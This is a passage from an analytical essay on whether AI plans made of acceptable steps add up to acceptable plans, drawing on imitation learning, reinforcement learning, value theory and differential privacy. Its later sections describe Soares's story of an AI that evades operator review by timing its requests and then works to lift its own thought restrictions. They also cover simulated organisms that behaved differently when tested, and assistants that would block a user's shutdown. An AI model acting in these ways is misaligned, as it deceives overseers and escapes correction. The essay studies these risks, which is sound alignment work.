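Suppose the imitator now has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of two units, then $u = 2$ and the bound for the 100-step task falls from 10 to 0.2.

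This works well for a car that drifts towards the edge of a road, since a good driver can steer it back. It works less well for the hospital, because no expert can restore records once the last copy is gone, so $u$ may be as large as the number of steps remaining. The better bound therefore gives the least protection against irreversible harm.

How fast errors grow also depends on the kind of action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do. This can happen even in a stable system if the imitator follows a simple, smooth rule, but they also show that sufficiently varied expert demonstrations can prevent it. When actions are discrete, as they are for a language model choosing its next word, errors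 grow at most polynomially, and they cite work in which the length of the task sometimes makes no difference.

Experiments on language models have found some compounding anyway. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

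The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. They counted a new answer as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models still made more errors on turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Larger models handled a long record better, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of just continuing the text. Alternatively, earlier turns may have influenced the models less because their previous reasoning was no longer in the record. Either way, the result weakens the case that errors inevitably compound. But it concerns arithmetic, and a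 model that recovers from a wrong sum will not necessarily go back to avoiding harm after taking a harmful step.

### Does reinforcement learning invent new steps?

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise in states that its own actions lead to, which should reduce compounding errors. It could also undermine premise 1 by rewarding steps that never appeared in the earlier training data.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. One test is to give the original model many attempts at a problem and see whether it eventually finds what the trained model finds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a small Qwen3 model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10 to 19 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, both versions solved about 61 per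 cent at least once.

They also let the original model write solutions, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed, they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Most of the replacements they examined in successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording. That seems to favour the optimist, since the trained model mostly writes what the original would have written.

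But tokens are very small units of text. In an average solution of about 6,200 tokens, 4 per cent is about 250 replacements, and each one affects everything the model writes afterwards. The solutions became nearly twice as long as the original model's. A few familiar words can therefore lead to a line of reasoning that the original model would rarely have followed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths that the original model lacked.

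*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it does create them. On this account, training strengthens small tasks that the model can already do and builds them into longer chains of reasoning that were previously absent. This is a claim about new capabilities, but it is compatible with premise 1, because the parts are familiar and only the combination is new. Neither paper shows a model inventing a step from nothing. Nor do they rule it out for larger systems that train for longer and act in the world, where an AI might develop new tools or concepts and then use them as steps. (Whether a model can complete a task that requires a skill it has never seen is a further question.)

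### What would show that a step is new?

Sampling from the original model is a reasonable start, but it cannot prove that a step is new. If a step never appears in 256 attempts, the model might still produce it about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers can also calculate the probability the model assigns to a particular text, but any exact wording of a long step will be improbable. They would have to decide which other wordings count as the same step, which brings back the problem of description.

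For premise 1, a step can be new even if the original model often produces it. The best test of whether a step is familiar is probably whether training varied the facts that would change the verdict on it. By this test, deleting the hospital's last copy is familiar only if training included cases with and without another copy, and distinguished between them.

Developers can apply this test only to facts they have thought of, so it would help if an agent could recognize unfamiliar situations itself. Plaut describes an attempt at this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random, perhaps because only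 the position of a small yellow object had changed.

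## When do acceptable steps add up to an acceptable plan?

Even if every step of a new plan is familiar and a model judges each one correctly, the optimistic argument still depends on its third premise, that a plan is acceptable if all its steps are.

### Why proofs are different

The premise that acceptable steps add up to an acceptable plan sounds plausible partly because some reasoning does work this way. In a mathematical proof, each line follows from earlier ones by a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. If the assumptions are true and every line obeys the rules, the conclusion is true however long the proof is, so checking each line is enough to check the whole proof.

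A later step in a plan can make an earlier one harmful, unlike in a proof, where a true line stays true whatever follows it. For example, if a hospital has two copies of its records, an agent can delete one harmlessly, but if it then deletes the other, the records are lost.

A few properties pass from steps to plans. If no step spends any money, the plan spends none. However, if every step costs less than $100, the plan can still cost thousands. An agent can also check what each step would result in before taking it. If it starts with two copies of the records and refuses any step that would leave none, the records will survive a plan of any length. Computer scientists call a condition like "at least one copy remains" an invariant. An invariant protects only what people thought to include in it, and the check can fail if two agents delete copies at the same time.

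### The storage bill in numbers

Let $a$ be 1 if the agent deletes the local copy and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ be the same for the remote copy. Suppose the result is worth

$$V(a,b)=10a+10b-1000ab.$$

Each deletion saves 10 units, and losing the records costs 1,000.

| Local copy | Remote copy | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| kept | kept | 0 |
| deleted | kept | +10 |
| kept | deleted | +10 |
| deleted | deleted | −980 |

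The interaction term, $-1000ab$, is zero unless the agent deletes both copies. An agent that judges each deletion from the starting position values each at +10, so it expects the plan to be worth +20. Each value is correct for that deletion alone, but the interaction makes the whole plan worth −980.

Now suppose the agent judges the steps in order, knowing everything it has already done. Deleting the local copy raises the value from 0 to 10, so it is worth +10. Deleting the remote copy then lowers the value from 10 to −980, so it is worth −990. The two add up to −980, the true value of the plan.

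This is no accident of the numbers. If a plan passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

$$V(s_n)-V(s_0)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[V(s_k)-V(s_{k-1})\bigr],$$

because the value at which each step ends is the value from which the next one starts, and the two cancel. The equation holds for any $V$, however strongly the steps interact. So interaction alone does not defeat step-level judgement. The agent goes wrong when it values a step in some state other than the one in which it will take that step.

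### The performance difference lemma

Real actions have uncertain results, and some of their effects are delayed. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same cancellation also works under these conditions. Their result is now called the performance difference lemma, and researchers still build on it, for example in *Action Shaping* (2026).

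Take an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$. Write $V^{\pi}_h(s)$ for the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ at time $h$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. Write $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ for the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. The difference is the action's advantage,

$$A^{\pi}_h(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)-V^{\pi}_h(s).$$

It measures how much better or worse it is to depart from the old policy once, with this action, than not to depart from it at all. For a task of $H$ steps that starts in state $s_0$, the lemma is

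$$V^{\pi'}_0(s_0)-V^{\pi}_0(s_0)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\pi'}\bigl[A^{\pi}_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

In words, the new policy's gain over the old one is the sum of the advantages of its actions, averaged over the states the new policy reaches. (This version is an exercise in the lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma*. Kakade and Langford's version covers tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less.) In the hospital's case, if the old policy is to leave both copies alone, the advantages are +10 and −990, as before.

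So if every action has an advantage of zero or more in the states the new plan actually reaches, the plan is at least as good as carrying on as before. This version of premise 3 is true, but it is hard to apply because whoever judges the steps must assess each action's advantage in those states.

One requirement is that the value of a step include its long-run effects. Suppose the hospital has already told the data centre not to renew its contract, so the remote copy will disappear at the end of the month. If the agent does nothing, the hospital saves 10 units and keeps its local copy. If the agent deletes the local copy today, the eventual outcome is −980. The deletion therefore has an advantage of −990, although it saves money today and both actions look routine. A judge who counts only the immediate saving would approve it. The example also shows that the lemma determines the total but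 not which step is blamed, which depends on what would have happened anyway.

Good plans often include a step that makes things worse for a while, and here too the judge needs to know what comes next. For example, copying the records to a cheaper server might cost 20 units, and retiring the old server afterwards might save 50. If the plan stopped after the copying, that step would be worth −20, and an agent that refused every negative step would never save the 50. To approve the copying, the agent has to assume that the rest of the plan will follow. Judging the step correctly therefore already involves most of a judgement of the plan, so premise 3 becomes true only because premise 2 now includes that judgement.

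### Values measured in the wrong states

The lemma averages over the states that the new policy reaches, but training data usually come from states that an old policy reached. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". The same mismatch lets an imitator's errors compound once it enters unfamiliar states.

In the hospital's case, suppose the local copy was already missing in one of every 1,000 training examples in which an agent could delete the remote copy. The average advantage of deleting the remote copy in those examples is

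$$10-1000\times 0.001=+9.$$

A model that has learned only this average will approve the deletion. In the new plan, the agent always reaches that decision with the local copy gone, so the advantage is −990 every time. That state is 1,000 times as common as it was in training, so its contribution to the average loss per decision rises from 0.99 to 990. Kakade and Langford's bound on how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one contains this kind of ratio.

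They propose two remedies. The agent should sometimes start from states it would rarely reach by itself, so that its data cover them. It should also change its behaviour gradually, by following the new policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. If the hospital's agent makes each deletion independently with probability $\alpha$, the expected value is

$$20\alpha-1000\alpha^2.$$

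The first term is the gain that an observer of the old states would predict, and the second is the penalty for reaching new ones. When $\alpha$ is very small, the prediction is nearly right. The expected value peaks at $\alpha=0.01$ and is negative above 0.02. A new measurement at the peak would show no advantage to further deletion. Moving slowly and measuring again therefore keeps the old judgements roughly valid. But even at the peak, the agent destroys the records once in 10,000 attempts. That may be acceptable in a video game, where the agent can start again.

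### Harms too small to notice

Premise 3 can fail even when steps don't interact, if "acceptable" allows a little harm. Suppose an agent approves any step that does less than 1 unit of harm. If a plan has 1,000 steps that each do 0.9 units, the agent approves every step, but the plan does 900 units of harm. Value is additive here, and the premise fails because the agent counts each small harm as zero.

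The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have a victim, and each turns the dial on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victims end up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, since an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

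An agent could do something similar by itself. To save space, it might reduce the resolution of the hospital's stored scans by 1 per cent every month. No doctor could see the difference between one month and the next, but after 100 months the scans would have about 37 per cent of their original resolution. Comparing each month's scans with the originals, rather than with the previous month's, would reveal the problem.

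Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) raises a harder problem. A man wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, if at all, so he always prefers to take the money. At the highest settings he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.

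His preferences run in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. No assignment of numbers to the settings can match these preferences, because a number that rises at every step cannot end up lower than it began. The performance difference lemma needs numbers that match, so it doesn't apply to his case. One response is that some of his weekly choices are mistakes, because a difference in pain can be real without being noticeable. Quinn instead took the preferences to be reasonable, and advised the man to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, which requires judging the plan as a whole.

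Quinn's case could also arise with learned values, because nothing guarantees that they fit a single scale. A model with dispositions like the self-torturer's could follow its values at every step and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

### Keeping a budget

Data privacy specialists routinely deal with steps that are safe individually but can be harmful together, and they have a good method for it. For example, a hospital may want to publish statistics about its patients without revealing anything about a particular one. A single table might be safe, but someone who subtracts one published total from another may be able to isolate one patient's record.

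Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any release can depend on one person. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A randomized method $M$ of answering questions has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

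In a release with a privacy loss of $\varepsilon=0.1$, one person's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent. Over several releases, these factors multiply in the worst case, so the values of $\varepsilon$ add, a rule called basic composition. The total loss for 100 such releases is therefore at most 10, which allows one record to multiply the probability of an answer by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. That is hardly any protection. A sharper theorem lowers the total to about 6.3 if the hospital accepts, roughly speaking, a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

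A limit on each release alone would allow an unlimited total, so the usual practice is to set a limit on the total, subtract each release from it, and stop answering when nothing is left.

An AI agent could clearly keep a budget for harms that simply add up and have a natural unit, such as money spent or emissions released. A budget is harder to keep when the harm from one step depends on the others. Differential privacy can handle such interactions because its limit holds whatever else an attacker already knows. The equivalent for the hospital would be to value each deletion in the worst state in which it could occur. Both deletions would then count as −990, and the agent would refuse to make either. This is safe, since a plan can't do harm if each of its steps is harmless in every possible state, but the hospital would save nothing. Differential privacy has a drawback too, because the random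 noise that protects patients makes the statistics less accurate.

### Wholes with a value of their own

The hospital's two deletions matter only because of their effects. Some philosophers think that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts even after we count every effect. G. E. Moore defended this idea in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he claimed that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". He called such wholes organic.

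In Moore's example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and awareness by itself has little, but awareness of a beautiful object has great value. Moore distinguished a part, which belongs to the good thing itself, from a means to it. A means could be replaced by another with the same result, and its value can change from good to bad with the circumstances. By this test the storage plan is not an organic whole, since nobody cares about a deletion for its own sake.

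Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) gives examples closer to a plan. Some philosophers think a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if both contain the same days in a different order. Others think a varied life is better than a life of identical days, each as good as any of the varied ones. Critics reply that variety prevents boredom and improvement also has good effects, so these patterns may be valuable only for what they cause.

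If organic wholes exist, an agent could predict every consequence of a plan, judge each part correctly on its own, and still misjudge the plan. The agent that deletes both copies may have failed only at prediction. But an agent that planned someone's life as a series of good days, each slightly worse than the last, would have predicted the outcome correctly. It would lack a value that responds to the pattern, so its values would fail to compose even though its skills did.

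Philosophers' most discussed example is pleasure at another person's pain. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, works through it with invented numbers. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain, his pleasure taken alone is worth +5, the whole state is worth −10, and nothing else in it has any value. On Moore's view, the pleasure keeps its +5, and the state has an additional value of −15 as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore needed such wholes because he held that the value of pleasure could not depend on what caused it.

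### Ways to avoid organic wholes

There are several ways to resist Moore's conclusion, and they have different consequences for an agent that judges step by step. One is to look for a part that Moore overlooked. Zimmerman suggests a few candidates that might account for the missing −15, such as the inappropriateness of John's emotion. He thinks they deserve investigation, though they are hard to reconcile with his own account of what parts are.

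Another response is that a part's value can change with its context. Kant held something like this about happiness, which he thought was good only in a person with a good will. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues more generally that even intrinsic value varies with context, because values and reasons are essentially linked. On this view John's pleasure is simply bad, and the whole needs no extra value. The total can be −10 either way, but the difference matters for judging individual steps. A judge who values each part in isolation will leave out Moore's −15, but can get the full total by valuing each part in its context.

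Zimmerman himself proposes that "John is pleased" is too thin a description to have any value, good or bad. Only a fuller description, which includes what John is pleased about, can have one. This resembles the earlier problem with "delete a file". If he is right, values might still add up once the parts are detailed enough, but he does not settle how detailed they must be. The possible answers range from every state having its own value to only the entire world having one, in which case nobody could judge a step without judging everything.

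Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity more radically, arguing that it usually seems false because people count the same thing twice. If the value of "X and Y" always equalled the value of X plus the value of Y, then the value of X would have to be twice itself, since "X and X" just means X, and everything would be worth zero. Brown shows that if additivity applies only to parts that do not overlap, it can fit any values one likes for complete outcomes, because one can start with the outcomes and work backwards to the values of the parts.

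His method works for the storage example. There are four possible outcomes, and the smallest parts in his system are statements that one of them did not happen. Working backwards gives these values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---:|
| The agent did not keep both copies | −320 |
| The agent did not delete only the local copy | −330 |
| The agent did not delete only the remote copy | −330 |
| The agent did not delete both copies | +660 |

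Each outcome contains the three statements that are true of it. Deleting both copies is therefore worth $-320-330-330=-980$, and deleting only the local copy is worth $-320-330+660=+10$. Value is additive after all, but deleting both copies still destroys the hospital's records.

This does defend additivity, but it doesn't support premise 3, because these parts are not steps. Nobody can carry out "did not delete only the local copy" as a separate action. Brown claims that additivity is insignificant when the parts cannot exist by themselves. The steps of a plan can exist by themselves, since an agent can delete one copy and then stop. This makes them more like the two halves of a painting. For such parts, Brown says, additivity is significant and also quite implausible. Two halves may look dull separately but form a striking contrast together.

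He also discusses an alternative from the philosopher Graham Oddie, who requires only that values add up under some way of dividing outcomes into independent features. Kant thought it good for virtuous people to be happy and vicious people to be unhappy, so the value of happiness depends on virtue. But if the features are "is virtuous" and "gets what they deserve", each can make the same contribution in every case. Oddie's method can't work for the hospital's plan, because two of the four outcomes' values would need to have the same sum as the other two, and −980 makes that impossible for every pairing.

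The values of the steps add up if the steps are described as "delete a spare copy" (+10) and "delete the last copy" (−990). The second description depends on the first step, because the agent can't delete the last copy until it has deleted the spare. For the values to add up, the descriptions have to include what the agent has already done.

### Outcomes and acts

Moore, Zimmerman and Brown write about how good or bad a state of affairs is. The performance difference lemma also starts from the value of outcomes, which it divides among actions. But people also judge acts as permissible or wrong, as Parfit does with the torturers, and those judgements need not follow the value of the outcome.

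Brown explains the argument in Kagan (1988), *The additive fallacy*, with an example from James Rachels. A man sets out to drown his innocent cousin. In one case he does so. In the other, he finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he dies. The man seems equally bad in both cases. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight here, and so has none in euthanasia either. Kagan objects that this assumes each factor adds the same amount everywhere. A factor that makes no difference in one setting may make a large difference in another, for example if it multiplies the effect of something else instead of adding to it.

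The storage formula has a term like that. Deleting the remote copy makes no difference to $-1000ab$ when $a=0$, and a difference of 1,000 when $a=1$. Developers who test an agent by changing one step while holding everything else fixed can easily commit the fallacy Kagan identified. They would find that deleting the remote copy is fine while the local copy is in place, then conclude that it is fine whether or not the local copy exists. Feedback on single steps can teach a model the same mistake. Brown replies that this is only a naive additive fallacy, since a properly defined additivity is compatible with the judgements that seem to refute it. But a developer's test compares separate actions, so the naive mistake is the relevant one.

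Judging plans by their acts can also make premise 3 true. If a plan is acceptable whenever it contains no forbidden act, then a plan made of permitted acts is acceptable by definition. For example, an agent that never lies at any step will not lie in the plan as a whole. The protection this gives depends on what the rules forbid. A rule against deleting the last copy would save the hospital's records if the agent knows which copy is the last. A rule against deleting any copy would save them without that knowledge, but it would also prevent the agent from cutting the bill by deleting anything.

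## Can a deceptive plan form from thoughts that each look harmless?

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares argues that a plan can deceive people without containing any thought about deceiving them. If he is right, training an AI to drop such thoughts would not be enough to prevent deceptive plans, because some of those plans would contain no such thought to drop. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to believe that simply penalizing deception in training had a decent chance of working.

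People already knew of two problems with that idea. Developers may be unable to read a model's thoughts well enough to find the deceptive ones, in which case they can only train against deceptive outputs. If they can read its thoughts, training against the deceptive ones may teach the model to think in ways they can't read. Soares accepts both problems but thinks there is a deeper one, which he explains with a story.

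### The laboratory that kept slowing down

An AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends lists of experiments to a human-run biology laboratory. Its developers trained it against deceptive outputs, which gave it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception.

To save time, the AI combines many experiments into the longest set of instructions it has ever sent. It checks the plan by simplifying it and looking for flaws in the simpler version, a technique that has recently worked well. It finds that in past requests, the laboratory took longer to start work on longer instructions, and the delays grew faster than the length. From this pattern, the AI estimates a more than 1 per cent chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

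The delays occur because the operators read long instructions before approving them, and often reject very long ones. The AI remembers no rejections, because its developers left them out of its memory and training so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It can't think about the operators' review either, since the mechanism treats that as a first step towards deception. It notices only an unexplained delay, and it has learned in training to avoid accidents that tie up valuable resources.

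The AI therefore treats the delay like any other obstacle. It tries to find ways to shorten the instructions. It also looks for the kinds of instruction that cause delays, and finds that unfamiliar ones take longer and that the delays vary with the kinds of questions the operators ask that day. The mechanism then stops the AI's next thoughts, which would be about the operators.

A process that monitors the AI's reasoning detects that this line of thought has stalled and restarts it. When it stalls again, the process tries another general technique, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there. The AI represents the situation as a graph, a network of points joined by weighted links. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights include how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search then finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen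 much smaller requests first and wait for a particular weekday to send the long one.

This plan evades the operators' review, but the mechanism doesn't react because it has never been used on graphs. The AI uses the same sort of graph for strategy games and for routing network traffic, so extending the mechanism to graphs might damage those skills.

In the last part of the story, the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms and finds that every thought makes sense in those terms. It then looks into why it couldn't have those thoughts before, discovers that it cannot think about certain topics, and starts trying to fix that.

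Soares calls the story unlikely and far too specific, and he expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. He claims that any set of mental tools good enough for this engineering work could combine in many ways, including some its makers did not want.

### Why blocking thoughts may not be enough

"Deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts," Soares writes. In the story, avoiding review would help the AI finish its work whether or not the AI can think about review. A system that is good at finding and using facts can discover this in many ways, so it may still do so after developers block one of them.

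Developers can't block every route to a deceptive plan by removing the techniques that could produce one, because simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle is a large part of intelligence. Training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts takes away little of its ability, but training it not to combine useful techniques in new ways would severely limit what it can do.

Soares also expects little warning before an AI becomes deceptive, because a technique can improve gradually on thousands of innocent problems and then produce deception the first time the AI applies it to a problem that its aversions had kept it from solving. So he thinks early success at training an AI to be honest would be weak evidence about later systems. He compares this to the way some people would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but would be willing to drop a nuclear bomb on tens of thousands.

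In an extreme case, the AI might decide it isn't clever enough for the job and write another AI to do it, without copying its own safeguards into the new system. Leaving something out of a program isn't obviously deceptive, so a mechanism that screens for thoughts about manipulating people could easily miss it.

### Was every thought really harmless?

The story looks like a counterexample to premise 3, that acceptable steps make an acceptable plan. But a defender of the premise could say that one step was unacceptable, because timing a request to get less scrutiny is a way of evading review, even if the AI works out the timing on a graph. On this reading premise 2 failed instead, because the mechanism didn't recognize an unacceptable step in an unfamiliar form. The hospital's second deletion is similarly ambiguous, since it is harmless under one description and disastrous under another. Whichever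 premise failed, a mechanism that checks thoughts one by one, in the terms it learned in training, will miss the plan.

The story also depends on particular training choices. The AI has a goal that it can advance by evading review, and it has no goal of keeping its operators properly informed. Its developers trained it against certain thoughts, which left it unable to consider why operators might want to read its instructions, as an honest agent would need to do.

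The missing memories also gave the AI a stronger motive to avoid review. If it had remembered earlier rejections, it would have known that a refusal was likely and would have had no reason to fear a 200-year lock-up. Review would still have taken time, but that is a much weaker motive.

Commenting on a draft of the essay, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought the AI's failure was that it did not understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed. He thinks an AI could understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it, and that making it care is the hard part. Xu also wondered why the AI would get around its aversions through an abstract graph instead of something far more mundane, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question.

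Soares sees at least two possible solutions. One is to build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, so that however hard it thought about deceiving its operators, it would correctly conclude that it shouldn't. The other is to make sure its thoughts never combine in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception. He thinks people who expect honesty training to be easy are relying on the second solution, which would require a very deep understanding of how the AI thinks. Developers would probably also have to restrict the subjects it could think about and employ many experts to review its new combinations of ideas.

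### Can an aversion become a desire?

One critic objected that the AI in the story plans and searches to build the bacterium but is honest only by reflex. If it also had a strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would apply the same ingenuity to being honest. It might look for ways its plans could mislead people and be glad to find them early.

The critic suggested how punishment might produce a desire about a desire. A child who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the child may come to dislike the wanting too. An AI punished for deception might similarly come to dislike wanting to deceive.

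Another participant in the discussion replied that deception is much less clear-cut than touching a stove. Training would begin with simple signs of deception, and the AI would have to work out for itself what its aversions to them had in common. It might then treat the aversions as obstacles to its project rather than as guidance. He also thought that "invent this machine" was an easier target for training than "avoid everything in this large and vague category".

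The critic saw no reason why the project must win. Two desires can compete and remain in balance, as they would in an agent that values $\log A+\log B$. Suppose the agent devotes a share $t$ of its effort to the project and the rest to keeping its operators informed. If it values

$$\log t+\log(1-t),$$

it will divide its effort equally. It will never give up honesty entirely, because its score falls without limit as either share approaches zero. But if it values $2t+(1-t)$, it will put everything into the project. So a stable balance is possible, but this doesn't show that training would produce one.

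The critic called punishing deceptive motives a poor plan, partly because developers would also be punishing the AI for getting caught. He added that punishment may make an AI reluctant to ask whether its plan is deceptive, much as people who hate being wrong avoid looking for their own mistakes. Rewarding honest behaviour might work better, since it would give the AI a reason to check.

### An AI that checks for workarounds

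Other defenders of honesty training imagined an AI that is averse both to deception and to getting around its own scruples. One compared it to a business whose owners believe they must never break certain rules. Someone proposes turning their problem into a graph, searching it for the best route, and hiring contractors to carry out whatever plan the search finds. A colleague objects that this looks like a way around the rules and insists on checking what the contractors would do.

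An AI like this would translate the graph's solution back into plain terms and check whether it would mislead anyone. In Soares's story, the AI already translates the solution, but it does so only to learn why its earlier thoughts had stalled. So checking for deception may require little extra ability, though the AI would have to want to do it.

Sceptics replied that such a check would eventually miss something unless it improved as fast as the AI's other abilities. They argued that to keep up, the AI would have to use its full intelligence to avoid deception, and that giving an AI any goal that firmly is the alignment problem. The defender largely agreed, but thought "don't deceive people" might be simpler to learn than most goals. He also found Soares's view plausible.

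The amount of searching also matters. As an invented example, suppose that a search finds $n$ deceptive plans that all work better than any honest one, and that a separate detector catches each of them with a probability of 99 per cent. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is

$$1-0.99^n.$$

The chance that at least one deceptive plan escapes detection is about 10 per cent for ten plans and over 99.99 per cent for a thousand. A fixed detector therefore gives less protection as the AI searches harder. However, if all the plans rely on the same trick, the detector will probably catch all of them or none, so the risk stays near 1 per cent. If the AI actually prefers honest plans, more searching also helps it find better honest ones.

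### How often would this happen?

Soares's story shows that a harmful recombination is conceivable, but not how common it would be. Another researcher said an AI would deceive people if it had a goal, deception were a good way to achieve it, and nothing in the AI stopped it from finding and carrying out that strategy. He thought experimenters could test for this in fairly simple settings. His opponent replied that the result would depend on how capable the AI was, how much it stood to gain, and how many complicated behaviors the setting allowed.

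Something like deception has arisen at least once without deceptive thoughts. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause in the test environment and to copy themselves at full speed outside it. When he made the test harder to detect, they began to speed up at random, so some of them passed. He solved the problem by monitoring the organisms continuously and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

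These organisms had no thoughts for Ofria to inspect, so the case supports Soares's claim that deception need not involve deceptive thinking. But evolution tried many variants and kept those that passed the test, while the AI in the story gets round its safeguards on a single task, so we can infer little from the case about how often a trained model would do the same. It does suggest developers should directly monitor the outcome they care about where they can.

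### Assembling a strong system from weak ones

A related dispute concerns a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for building a powerful AI out of weaker ones. Let $H$ be a person and $A_n$ the current AI assistant. The person works with many copies of the assistant, giving each a small part of a larger problem. This is the amplification step. Developers then train a faster system to do what the whole team did, which is called distillation, and it becomes the next assistant:

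$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)).$$

Repeating these steps should produce more and more capable assistants. If each step preserves alignment, which Christiano defines as trying to do what people want, the last assistant will be aligned as well.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected to the amplification step, arguing that a whole assembled from well-behaved parts need not behave well itself. He used the philosopher John Searle's example of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole can be said to understand Chinese, the man does not, and if the room orders food, his tastes have no effect on the order. Similarly, decent people who each carry out a tiny part of a computation can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is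 doing.

Yudkowsky asked how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. Each worker would last one day, long enough to learn algebra but not much more. He suspected that together they would be running a powerful AI program that none of them understood.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out a search that pursued bad ends. He hoped to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimization (searching for ways to achieve ends their users would reject), combine them without introducing any, and repeat the process. So his argument doesn't rely on premise 3, but it does require that combining the agents adds no harmful optimization.

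In another discussion, Christiano gave an example of how easily this condition can fail. Suppose one assistant answers the question "What does the user want?" and another works out how best to achieve it. Both tasks sound harmless, but the resulting plan might include stopping the user from switching the system off, because a shutdown would get in the way of achieving what the user wants. He would instead have the assistants ask what they should do given their best guess about the user's wishes, so that each smaller question includes the purpose of the whole plan. They would also reject any step that takes control away from the user.

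### Can people divide up hard thinking?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether people could divide difficult thinking into small pieces and still understand them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepted that 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, could probably match one scientist working for a year. He doubted that any number of scientists could do it in ten minutes each without becoming "human transistors", following instructions without knowing their purpose. A week would give each scientist time to learn what others had discovered and add to it, but ten minutes might not.

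Christiano answered that a group can share an idea without any one member holding all of it. For example, if a theory has to satisfy two constraints, a different person can handle each one. A flash of insight is harder to divide, but the group could replace it with a brute-force search and then check the results. He acknowledged that such a search might find a way to fool the people checking it. As in Soares's story, the search is a routine technique, and safety depends on whether someone can recognize what is wrong with the result.

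Another reader compared the system to a company, which can achieve more than any of its employees, usually without going badly wrong. He thought companies avoid serious failures because executives have a rough picture of the whole plan and middle managers watch the parts. This is some evidence that people can supervise work they don't fully understand, although he noted that small teams inside a company have limited power to do harm.

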